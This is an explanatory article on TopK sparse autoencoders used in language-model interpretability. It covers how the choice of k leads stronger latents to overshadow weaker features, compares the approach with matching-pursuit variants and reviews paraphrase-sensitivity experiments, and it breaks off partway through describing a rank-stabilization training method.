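# Feature overshadowing and sensitivity to k in TopK sparse autoencoders

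## What a TopK sparse autoencoder computes and what k controls

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train to break down the internal state of another network. It takes a vector of numbers from inside that network, represents it with a few active units out of a very large number, and reconstructs the vector from those few. A TopK sparse autoencoder limits the number of active units by scoring every unit, keeping the k highest scores and setting the rest to zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which algorithms a trained network has learned, use these autoencoders to list the concepts that a language model represents on a given piece of text. The resulting list depends on the selection step and on the value of k, which researchers choose before training.

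### Features, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes one activation vector per token. In GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model used in many of these experiments, each vector has 768 entries. Trying to interpret single neurons mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

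Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation. On their account a feature, meaning something the model represents, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

$$x = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + \dots$$

Here w_i is the direction of feature i and a_i is its strength on this input. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, the presence of one feature looks like a faint presence of its neighbours, which is called interference.

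The smallest demonstration in Toy Models of Superposition puts five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, the trained network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine of about 0.31, so measuring one feature with a dot product gives about 0.31 even when only its neighbour is present. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together.

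It remains uncertain how much of the toy picture carries over to real models, as Elhage and colleagues warned. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) adds that features may share dimensions because they are related (for example, rock, paper and scissors in one group, and heads and tails in another), and that treating such features as independent directions loses information. Sparse autoencoders do treat them that way, but Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) argue in a footnote to *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be partly wrong.

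Ideally, the autoencoder learns a dictionary with one entry per feature. Each entry, called a latent, is a unit of the autoencoder with one direction for scoring the input and another for rebuilding it. Nothing guarantees that these latents match the model's features.

### One forward pass

The whole computation fits in three lines.

$$s = W_{enc}(x - b) + b_{enc}$$

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(s))$$

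$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b$$

The vector b centres the data. Each row of W_enc is the encoder direction of one latent, and the entries of s are the latents' scores, or pre-activations. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. ReLU then sets any negative scores among those k to zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, and the decoder sums the columns of the active latents, weighted by their activations z. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over a large set of input activations, and the loss has no sparsity term.

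Implementations differ in small ways. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), the OpenAI paper that brought the method to large language models, omits the offset b_enc. In its tests, omitting b_enc slightly slowed convergence but did not affect the final error. The paper also reports that the ReLU is nearly redundant, because the k largest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of k.

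Suppose a TopK sparse autoencoder has five latents and k = 2, and its input x is a three-dimensional activation. b_enc is zero, and each latent uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If x = (2.5, 1.2, 0.3) and b = (0.5, 0, −0.5), then x − b = (2.0, 1.2, 0.8).

| Latent | Direction | Score | Activation with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
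| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.24 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.36 | 0 |

The output is 2.0 times the first direction plus 1.2 times the second plus b, which gives (2.5, 1.2, −0.5). The first two coordinates are exact, and the third is off by 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64. The cutoff, the boundary between the k-th and the (k+1)-th score, lies between 1.2 and 0.8. Latent 3 falls just below it, although its score is well above zero. With k = 3 the reconstruction would be perfect. With k = 4 the fourth place would go to latent 4, but ReLU turns its negative score into zero, so only three latents would be active. L0, the average number of active latents per input, can therefore be slightly below k.

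The error left after reconstruction is the vector (0, 0, 0.8). The slope of the loss with respect to the activation of latent i is −2 times the dot product of its decoder direction with that vector. For latent 3 the slope would be −1.6. No other latent has a negative slope, so latent 3 is the only one whose activation would reduce the error if it rose. But TopK has replaced its score with a constant zero, so no gradient reaches its encoder direction. Its decoder direction gets no update either, because that gradient is proportional to the latent's activation, which is zero. Gradient descent instead updates b and tilts the decoder directions of latents 1 and 2 slightly towards the third direction. On other inputs, where latent 1 is active and the third direction is absent, gradient descent tilts latent 1's decoder direction back.

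### Why the method replaced the L1 penalty

The first sparse autoencoders for language models applied ReLU to every score, with no selection step, and added a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the activations (the L1 norm). Researchers wanted a low L0, the number of active latents, but used the sum instead because a count provides no usable gradient.

The sum of activations also falls when a latent that should be active gets weaker. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give an example with one latent, a true strength of 1, and λ = 1. The loss is (1 − f)² + f, where f is the activation, and its minimum is at f = 1/2, so the autoencoder returns half the input even though it could have reconstructed it perfectly. For a single latent of true strength a, the same calculation gives a − λ/2, so strong and weak activations lose the same amount. This effect is usually called shrinkage, and it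 is still a concern. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it distorts the reconstructed vector and degrades the measured effect on the language model.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains why it is hard to fix a ReLU autoencoder by tuning alone. A latent's score is high when its feature is present and low when it is absent, but the low score is often still slightly positive, so ReLU lets through small false positives. Lowering the latent's offset removes them but also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount. A hard selection rule avoids this problem by setting scores below a cutoff to zero and leaving those above it unchanged.

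Gao and colleagues tested this claim by freezing the set of latents a trained autoencoder had selected and re-optimising only the sizes of their activations. In the L1 autoencoders the activations tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had been shrinking them. In the TopK autoencoders they moved less, and in no consistent direction. Bal repeated the test on a small synthetic model in an independent preprint, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), and found an average rise of 22.5% for L1 and a change of −0.05% for TopK. Gao and colleagues found that the L1 autoencoders still performed worse after the correction, which suggests that, besides shrinking activations, the penalty leads to worse directions or a worse choice of latents.

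A more practical reason for using TopK is that k sets the sparsity directly. The L1 coefficient λ controls it only indirectly, so a researcher who wants a given L0 has to train several autoencoders and measure the L0 of each. In Bal's experiment, λ values of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced L0 values of about 14.7, 10.7, 7.9 and 4.4, while setting k to 4 and 13 produced 4.00 and 12.92. This makes it easy to compare two TopK autoencoders at equal sparsity. On GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations more accurately than the L1 design at a given sparsity. It roughly matched the Gated SAE, a design from the same year that uses separate calculations to decide whether a latent is active and how strongly.

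### Origins, and the values of k in use

Makhzani and Frey introduced the method in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) to learn image features, before it was used on language models. Their version also kept only the k largest units and sent the error back only through them, but it had no ReLU and used one shared set of weights for encoding and decoding.

They already saw that k changes what the units learn. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 1,000 units with k = 100 learned small local fragments. With k = 40 the strokes grew longer, and with k = 10 the units no longer split the digits into parts. A simple classifier using the learned features had an error rate of 1.54% at k = 40, 1.35% at k = 25 and 2.10% at k = 10. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, the best of the three values they reported was 150. The best k therefore depended on the data, and accuracy fell when k was too high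 or too low.

The 2013 paper also proves when the k highest scores belong to the right units. Suppose an input contains exactly k dictionary directions, with strengths running from z_1 (the strongest) down to z_k, and let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. Selection is certain to find the right k if

$$k\mu \le \frac{z_k}{2 z_1}.$$

The condition gets harder to meet as the weakest feature gets fainter relative to the strongest, and as directions overlap more. It gives no assurance at the scale of language models. The Welch bound implies that 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions must include a pair with a cosine of at least 0.036. With k = 32, the left side of the condition is then above 1, but the right side can never exceed 1/2. The theorem covers the worst case, so selection may still work well on typical inputs, but that has to be tested empirically.

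Gao and colleagues (2024; published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025) trained their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Their GPT-4 scaling experiments used values of k from 32 to 512. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, used 16, 32 and 64 on GPT-2 small and on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. These values are tiny fractions of the dictionary size. With k = 32 and 32,768 latents, about one latent in a thousand is active. Researchers usually choose k by convention or by sweeping over a few powers of two, since nobody knows how many features a real activation contains.

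Reconstruction error alone cannot determine the best k. It normally falls as k rises, because the decoder can use more latents, and a dictionary with low error can still be useless. Bal's synthetic model had 22 well-represented features with known directions. At k = 4, all 22 had a closely matching decoder direction (a cosine of at least 0.90). The share fell to 53% at k = 6, 23% at k = 9 and 11% at k = 13, while reconstruction error fell to about a thirtieth of its value at k = 4. The setting is very small, with eight-dimensional activations and fewer than two features present on an average input. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a language model, but raising k could also hurt feature recovery there.

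### A fixed budget and a missing gradient

Two properties of the selection step lie behind most of what goes wrong with it.

TopK selects the same number of latents, k, for every input. In the worked example, k is 2, so an activation with three features present gets only two active latents. If x − b were (2.0, 0.1, 0), with one real feature and a little noise, two latents would still be active, with latent 2 at 0.1. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and call it "likely suboptimal". They would rather constrain the average number of active latents than the number on each token.

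A latent outside the top k gets no reconstruction gradient on that input, no matter how much it would have improved the reconstruction. Missing the cutoff occasionally has little effect, because the latent still gets gradients on the inputs where it is selected. But a latent that is never selected gets no reconstruction gradient at all, which is why Gao and colleagues add an auxiliary loss for such latents.

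Two related designs let the number of active latents vary between inputs, and many experiments compare TopK with them. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, keeps the n × k highest scores across a batch of n inputs, so k is the average number of latents kept per input. After training, it uses a single fixed threshold instead. JumpReLU, in the form used in *Jumping Ahead*, keeps a latent's score if it exceeds that latent's learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero.

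Under a fixed threshold, whether a latent is active depends on its own score, but under TopK it also depends on the scores of all the other latents. A feature can therefore be present in the input while its latent stays inactive because stronger latents took the available places. Such a feature is overshadowed, and anyone who reads the inactive latent as evidence that the concept is absent will be misled. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) trained 256 TopK autoencoders on the open model Llama-3.1-8B and converted them to a threshold after training, partly to avoid this problem. The remaining questions are which features TopK hides in practice and how far the features that researchers report depend on their choice of k.

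## How stronger latents push a weaker one out of the selection

A present feature is overshadowed on an input only if its latent has a positive score and at least k other latents score higher. With the same weights and a large enough k, the latent would be active. If the latent's score is negative, the feature is not overshadowed, because increasing k would not activate the latent.

Researchers can rarely confirm that stronger latents have pushed out a weaker one in a language model, because the true features are unknown. A positive score just below the cutoff is weak evidence, because interference can also produce such a score. Synthetic data avoid this problem because the researcher chooses which features go into each input.

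"Feature overshadowing" has no settled definition, and papers describe the effect as competition, crowding or dropout. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, describes a few latents that monopolise the "TopK competition". *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) uses "crowding" in an unrelated sense, for the average cosine similarity between a latent's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours. This is a property of the dictionary, so it does not change from input to input.

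### Why a present feature can miss the cutoff

The simplest reason a weaker latent is left out is that the input contains more than k features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, with an average of 34 present in each input. With k = 34, even a perfect dictionary would have to leave out at least one feature whenever an input contained 35 or more.

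Overlapping latents can also push a weaker latent out of the selection, even when k is large enough for the features present. If several latents have directions close to one strong feature, they all score highly whenever that feature appears, so that one feature takes up several of the k places.

A feature can also miss the cutoff just because it is weak. If all the decoder directions are perpendicular, leaving out a latent with score s adds exactly s² to the squared error, so dropping the lowest scores minimises reconstruction error. But a direction that adds little to the activation vector's length could still matter to the model's later computation or to the person studying it. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* describes how, when a few signals drive most of the scores, a weaker latent that follows the same pattern as a dominant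 one peaks at the same time and so never outranks it. The supporting measurements come from autoencoders at initialisation, so they may not describe trained ones.

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, treats TopK as a way of allocating a limited number of active latents. Finding the allocation with the lowest error is hard, so TopK assumes that the largest scores probably mark the most important contributions. Ayonrinde calls this simplifying assumption the Monotonic Importance Heuristic. It can fail badly when latents overlap, even if the only goal is accurate reconstruction.

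### An example with three latents

In this example, A, B and C are perpendicular directions of length 1. The input is 3A + B, so A is present with strength 3, B with strength 1, and C is absent. The dictionary has three latents, each using a single direction for both scoring and rebuilding the input, and k = 2.

| Latent | Direction | Score on 3A + B | Score after subtracting 3A |
|---|---|---|---|
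| 1 | A | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9A + 0.436C | 2.7 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 1 |

TopK keeps latents 1 and 2 and drops latent 3, so B is lost. The output is 3A + 2.7(0.9A + 0.436C), or about 5.43A + 1.18C, and the squared error is 2.43² + 1² + 1.18² ≈ 8.3. Keeping latents 1 and 3 would have represented both features present with zero error.

Losing B accounts for only 1 of that 8.3. The other 7.3 comes from latent 2, which adds A a second time, along with some C that was not in the input. With k = 1 the error would have been 1, so selecting a second latent made the reconstruction much worse. With k = 3, latent 3 would also be active, but latent 2 would still add the extra A and C, leaving an error of 7.3.

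TopK scores all latents in parallel, each against the whole input. Latent 2's score of 2.7 comes entirely from A (0.9 × 3), which latent 1 already accounts for. TopK ranks the scores without checking whether two high scores have the same source.

TopK can drop B even when B is only slightly weaker than A. If a latent's direction has a cosine of c with a feature of strength a, that feature alone gives the latent a score of ca. It outranks the latent of a perpendicular feature of strength b whenever ca > b. Here c is 0.9, so TopK drops B when A is more than about 1.11 times as strong as B.

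At realistic values of k, one redundant latent can displace only a feature right at the cutoff, because a feature is dropped only when k other latents score higher. But in a large dictionary, many latents overlap slightly with any given feature. Suppose 32,768 latents had random directions in 768 dimensions and the encoder used those same directions to score the input. About 31 of them would have a cosine similarity above 0.11 with any given feature. With k = 32, one strong feature could then fill every place with its own latent and 31 latents for absent features, excluding any feature with less than about 11% of its strength. This is only a rough indication of scale, because trained directions are not random and a trained encoder can suppress many of these false scores.

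Near-copies like latent 2 seem to be uncommon. Lim and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, a small open language model, and found that near-duplicate latents were rare at k = 64, 128 and 256. This finding doesn't rule out latents that overlap moderately.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, selects latents in sequence. It picks the latent with the highest score, subtracts that latent's contribution, and scores the whole dictionary again on what is left. If r is the remainder and d_i is the direction of latent i, with length 1, each step computes

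$$j = \arg\max_i \; d_i \cdot r, \qquad z_j = d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - z_j d_j.$$

On the input 3A + B, the first step picks latent 1 with an activation of 3, leaving B as the remainder. Latent 2's score then falls from 2.7 to 0. The second step picks latent 3 with an activation of 1, leaving no remainder.

Each step of matching pursuit lowers the squared error by exactly z_j², so adding a latent can never make the reconstruction worse. But the search is greedy and never revisits an earlier choice. Suppose the input is A + B and the dictionary contains A, B and a blend, 0.7A + 0.7B + 0.14C. The blend scores 1.4 and the two correct latents score 1 each, so matching pursuit picks the blend first, and TopK would pick it too. In matching pursuit, the blend alone brings the squared error down to 0.04, and the second step adds one of the correct latents with an activation of only 0.02.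 The reconstruction is almost perfect, but the active latents are a misleading guide to what was in the input.

### What a separate encoder can learn to avoid

The three-latent example used the same directions for scoring and rebuilding. A standard TopK autoencoder has separate encoder weights, and training can use them to cancel some of the overlap. If latent 2's encoder direction were 2.29C, its score on 3A + B would be 0, and TopK would correctly choose latents 1 and 3. On an input that contained latent 2's decoder direction with strength t, its score would still be about t, because 2.29 × 0.436 ≈ 1. However, the encoder would also multiply any noise along C by 2.29.

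This correction works completely because the example has only three latents in three dimensions. When a dictionary has many more latents than dimensions, at least some latents will respond to other latents' directions, whatever encoder directions are chosen.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove a related limit in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*. In their setting, each feature is independently on or off, and the activation is the sum of the directions of the features that are on, plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to that of at least one other feature, no function of a single weighted sum of the input can give the exact probability that the feature is present for every input.

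Wet grass could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain is more likely, which makes the sprinkler less likely, even though the roof carries no direct information about the sprinkler. Statisticians call this explaining away. How much the wet grass counts towards the sprinkler depends on the other evidence, and a fixed weighted sum cannot fully capture that dependence.

Each score in a TopK autoencoder is a weighted sum of this kind. The ranking step adds some interaction between latents, but it uses only the sizes of their scores, not the overlap between their directions. The proof rules out exact probabilities but still allows good approximations, so it does not establish how much a trained encoder loses in practice.

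### What matching-pursuit autoencoders gained and cost

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual encoder with a fixed number of matching-pursuit steps to make MP-SAE. It scores inputs with its decoder directions, so it has about half the parameters of a standard autoencoder. On the MNIST digits, with 1,000 latents, it still reconstructed images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders at equal sparsity. With k fixed at 10, its reconstruction kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the others' levelled off.

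*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), by the same group, found a similar advantage on activations from four vision models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT). Latents in the MP-SAE dictionaries overlapped more overall than those in standard ones, but the latents active together on an input overlapped less. The standard autoencoders often selected overlapping latents for the same input, even though their dictionaries had little overlap overall. This is some evidence that parallel selection wastes places in the selection outside toy examples, although it does not show how many meaningful features are left out as a result.

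In a synthetic test with 20 features, some of which appeared only alongside a more general one, MP-SAE, which selects latents sequentially, recovered all the directions when the cosine between related features at the same level was 0 or 0.3. It recovered only part of the structure at 0.6 and did even worse at 0.9.

The method is also slower, because selecting 32 latents takes 32 rounds of scoring, each dependent on the one before, while TopK needs only one round. *From Flat to Hierarchical* lists the greedy search and possible fragility under extreme noise as limitations, and does not present MP-SAE as a superior architecture. Its evidence on language is preliminary and comes from a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on simple stories.

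MP-SAEs did less well on a harder benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on their synthetic data, at L0 values from 15 to 45. MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations better but were worse at matching the true directions and detecting when features were present. They conclude that MP-SAEs lower the error by exploiting superposition noise, the small overlaps between a large number of features, without finding the features themselves. The blend of A and B is a small example of how the wrong latents can still give a low error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report the same mismatch on SAEBench, a set of tests for language-model autoencoders, where MP-SAEs reconstruct well but score poorly on other measures.

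Better selection is also of limited use when the dictionary is poor. Vafaii and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which Barin-Pacela and others kept a trained autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with an iterative one. This did not close the gap in feature recovery.

BeFOND selects latents by repeatedly adjusting the activations so that overlapping latents suppress each other, and it updates the dictionary with a new rule that compensates for rare features. On Gemma 2 2B, single BeFOND latents detected labelled concepts better than those of BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders. This is encouraging for iterative selection in language models, but the new dictionary rule may account for part of the gain. The clearest evidence for the selection step comes from synthetic experiments, where suppression between latents mattered more as superposition increased.

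### Strong cues and diffuse components

Sequential selection cannot help when an input has far more non-overlapping components than the selection has places. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse such a case, modelling the activation on a piece of reasoning text as a cue plus a diffuse component. The cue is one direction that appears reliably, for example because the word "wait" keeps recurring. The diffuse component spreads over many directions and varies with phrasing and with how the text divides the problem into steps.

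Their paper writes k for the dimension and K for the budget. To keep k for the budget here, let m be the number of directions that the diffuse component covers. The activation is

$$h = a v_1 + b g,$$

where a is the strength of the cue and v_1 is its direction. The vector g is random, with an expected squared length of 1 spread evenly over m directions perpendicular to v_1. Each coordinate of the diffuse component therefore has a typical size of b/√m, which shrinks as m grows. The cue's coordinate stays at a.

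TopK is very likely to keep the cue unless it is extremely faint:

$$P(\text{cue not selected}) \le 2m \exp\left(-\frac{a^2 m}{2b^2}\right).$$

The expected share of the diffuse component's squared length that the active latents capture has an upper limit:

$$\text{captured share} \le \frac{k}{m}\left(2\ln(2m) + 2\right).$$

If m = 1,000, k = 32 and a = 0.2b, the cue has only 4% of the squared length of the diffuse component, yet the chance of missing it is below one in 200,000. The second formula limits the captured share of the diffuse component to 55%, but this bound is loose, and calculating the share directly for Gaussian coordinates gives about 20%. Capturing half would take a k of roughly 125, and k has to grow almost in proportion to m to keep the share constant.

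The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary of perpendicular directions and a Gaussian diffuse component with no preferred direction. It also assumes that latents are selected by absolute value. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the highest signed scores, so it would need separate latents for the positive and negative sides of each direction. The theorem does not model training, and Ma and colleagues say the theory's value is motivational.

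The assumption of an even spread probably matters most. If certain combinations of directions kept recurring, an autoencoder could learn one latent for each combination, which would then take up only one place in the selection. Real reasoning text presumably has some recurring combinations, so the loss could be much smaller than the formula gives.

Under the theorem's assumptions, keeping the k largest coordinates is the best choice. A sequential method that also ranked by absolute value would choose the same latents. A better encoder solves the problem in the three-latent example, but under these assumptions only a larger k or a different dictionary would.

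Ma and colleagues' experiments are consistent with the theory but do not test it directly. They selected latents that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text, then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into non-reasoning text. They report that this activated 45% to 90% of the latents across 22 configurations. The effect's strength varied a lot between models. With one reasoning dataset, 37 of 100 latents from Llama-3.1-8B met their criterion for a large effect, against 2 of 100 from Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoders for these two models apply thresholds at test time instead of ranking scores. The results therefore show that apparent reasoning latents often respond to surface cues, but not that those cues pushed a diffuse feature out of a top-k selection.

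## Features that drop out when a sentence is reworded

Two sentences with the same meaning should contain mostly the same features. If a latent is active on only one of them, overshadowing is a possible cause. Researchers can look for such cases in a real language model without knowing its true features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran this test on TopK autoencoders in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) and concluded that raising k makes rarely active latents less reliable, because more of them are close to the cutoff.

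### Measuring whether a latent survives a paraphrase

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) introduced feature sensitivity in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They pointed out that a latent's most activating examples may all be harmful requests even though the latent misses many other harmful requests. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 short texts that activate it and asked for similar new texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Human raters judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from real activating examples. The figure for real examples was 83%, so poor generation does not explain most of the failures.

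Huang and colleagues used paraphrases instead. GPT-4o rewrote each source text with instructions to keep the meaning but change the words and sentence structure, and the researchers checked the results by hand. For latent i, a source text x and its paraphrase x′, the sensitivity is

$$S_i = P(\text{latent } i \text{ active on } x' \mid \text{latent } i \text{ active on } x).$$

They ran each text through GPT-2 small, took the layer 8 activations of up to 64 tokens, and averaged them into one vector, which they fed to the autoencoder. They grouped latents by how often each one fires: "rare" latents fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, "medium" latents on 5% to 50%, and "common" latents on at least 50%.

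### Separating k from dictionary width

Larger autoencoders often have both more latents and a larger k. Going from 3,072 latents with k = 32 to 12,288 latents with k = 128 lowered rare-latent sensitivity from 0.650 to 0.585. Huang and colleagues trained every combination of three widths and three values of k to find out which change was responsible. They used three random seeds per combination and 10 million token activations per run.

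| Setting | Average rare-latent sensitivity |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 latents | 0.575 |
| 6,144 latents | 0.589 |
| 12,288 latents | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell by 14.8 percentage points as k rose and hardly changed with width. Raising k also reduced reconstruction error, which fell from 1.35 to 0.89 at 12,288 latents as k rose from 32 to 128. Someone choosing k to minimize reconstruction error would therefore pick the setting with the least stable rare latents.

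The averages may hide differences between widths, and the paper does not give the nine individual results. Its main comparison reports a sensitivity of 0.585 for 12,288 latents with k = 128. If that figure holds in this experiment, the two smaller values of k must average about 0.56 at the same width, so raising k did not reduce sensitivity there. But an appendix table gives 0.454 for the same configuration, which would imply that sensitivity fell sharply as k rose. The evidence for an effect of k is therefore stronger for the average across widths than for the widest dictionary, which the rest of the paper uses.

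The range that defines "rare" also covers different latents in different runs. The average firing rate across latents is at most k/width. This limit is 0.26% for 12,288 latents with k = 32 and 4.2% for 3,072 latents with k = 128, so a latent that fires on 1% of inputs fires unusually often for the first dictionary and unusually rarely for the second. This probably does not explain the main result, because changing width fourfold shifts the limit as much as changing k fourfold, and width had little effect.

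The problem may not be specific to rare latents. Between the smaller and larger configurations, medium latents fell from 0.683 to 0.617, about as much as rare ones. Common latents fell only from 0.998 to 0.956, but a latent that fires on most texts will usually fire on a paraphrase regardless of what it represents.

### Margins and the chance of dropping out

Huang and colleagues explain the effect of k with two distances. Let s₍ⱼ₎ be the j-th highest score on an input. The top-k margin is the gap at the cutoff:

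$$m = s_{(k)} - s_{(k+1)}.$$

A latent's active margin is its score minus the cutoff, which is the highest score among the rejected latents. If a latent scores 1.5 and the cutoff is 1.2, its active margin is 0.3. Rewording the sentence changes both scores, and the latent drops out if the difference between them falls by more than 0.3.

If these changes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a latent with active margin m drops out with probability

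$$P(\text{drop}) = \Phi\left(\frac{-m-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A smaller margin means a higher chance of dropping out. Huang and colleagues call an input near-cutoff if its top-k margin is below 0.01. The share of such inputs rose from 10% at k = 32 to 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128, and it barely changed with width.

They also sorted selected latents by active margin into eight groups of about 4,720 and measured how many in each group were inactive on the paraphrase. These measurements come from the autoencoder with 12,288 latents and k = 128.

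| Active margin | Dropped out | Mean rank on source | Mean rank on paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120.0 | 156.3 |
| 0.156–0.337 | 89.6% | 104.0 | 133.4 |
| 0.337–0.561 | 83.0% | 87.9 | 119.5 |
| 0.561–0.875 | 67.7% | 71.9 | 99.2 |
| 0.875–1.31 | 44.7% | 56.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.31–2.1 | 20.3% | 40.6 | 57.3 |
| 2.1–4.47 | 8.0% | 25.6 | 37.7 |
| 4.47–62.3 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 13.0 |

The trend is steep, but random variation at the cutoff cannot explain a drop rate of 94.1%. If rewording were equally likely to raise or lower a latent's margin, a latent just above the cutoff would drop out about half the time. Most of these latents had lower margins on the paraphrase. Some decline is expected because they were selected for scoring highly on one wording, and high scores that partly depend on chance tend to be lower on a second measurement.

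The groups also add up to almost exactly 128 latents for each of 295 text pairs. They therefore seem to cover every selected latent, whether rare or common, including some that were selected on the source text without a positive score.

A second statistic avoids grouping. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than a randomly chosen one that survived, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.728 at layer 8, and at the other layers tested it was:

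| Layer | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.850 | 0.837 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.747 |

The eight groups would imply an AUROC of about 0.90 for layer 8. The reported 0.728 probably comes from a narrower set of latents, and it is the safer estimate of how well the margin predicts dropout.

Even a high AUROC would not show that competition caused the losses, because weakly active latents might just be fragile. On a given text, the cutoff is the same for every latent, so ranking latents by active margin gives the same order as ranking them by score. Comparing latents with equal scores on texts with different cutoffs would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report this comparison.

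The near-cutoff share predicts sensitivity less well than the active margin does. As training went from 200,000 to 1 million to 10 million tokens in the largest dictionary, the share fell from 66.5% to 61.8% to 54.0%. If crowding at the cutoff were the main cause of low sensitivity, sensitivity should have risen, but it fell from 0.793 to 0.748 to 0.585. In an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, 74.4% of inputs were near the cutoff, yet rare-latent sensitivity was 0.929. However, Huang and colleagues caution against comparing this share between models, because each autoencoder has its own scale of scores.

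### Outranked, or no longer positive

When a sentence is reworded, a latent in a TopK autoencoder can become inactive in two ways. Its score can fall below the k-th highest, or it can stay in the top k with a score of zero or less, which ReLU sets to zero. The latent is overshadowed only if it loses its place in the top k while its score is still positive.

Huang and colleagues say they report the two kinds of dropout separately, but neither the main text nor the appendix gives a count for each. According to the appendix, a "substantial share" of the latents that left the top k already had non-positive scores on the source text, so they were never active. The appendix's examples of dropout use the looser criterion of leaving the top k. In one, a latent ranked 128th on a sentence about the band BIGBANG fell to 155th on the paraphrase, with an active margin of only 0.022. That drop in rank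 does not establish that an active latent became inactive.

The ranks in the table of margins suggest indirectly that many of the dropouts in the group with margins from 0.561 to 0.875 stayed in the top 128 but lost their positive score. In this group, 67.7% of latents dropped out, but the mean rank on the paraphrase was 99. If other latents had outranked all of the dropouts, each dropout would have ranked 129th or lower, and the survivors would have needed a mean rank of about 37 or better. That would be an implausibly large improvement on the group's mean rank of 72 on the source text.

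Huang and colleagues found that the k-th score was frequently negative as k grew. This is surprising because Gao and colleagues, who also worked on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, rarely saw non-positive scores among the top k at reasonable values of k. Averaging the tokens probably explains the difference. A latent's score is a weighted sum of the input plus a constant, so its score on the average of several vectors equals the average of its scores on them. Suppose a latent scores 12 on one token out of 40 and −0.5 on each of the others. Its score on the averaged vector is about −0.19, so it is inactive there, even though it scored high on one token and no other latent displaced it.

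### Pairwise rank stabilization

Huang and colleagues then tried to repair the ordering at the cutoff by adding a second term to the training loss. They call the method pairwise rank stabilization. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the usual reconstruction loss on individual token activations.
2. Take a source text and its paraphrase, average the token activations of each, and score both averaged vectors.
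3. List the latents that are selected and positive on the source.
4. On the paraphrase, find the R latents just below the cutoff, ranked k + 1 to k + R. These are the competitors.
5. Combine the competitors' scores s_j(x′) into one smooth average, B:

$$B = \tau\left(\log \sum_j e^{s_j(x')/\tau} - \log R\right).$$

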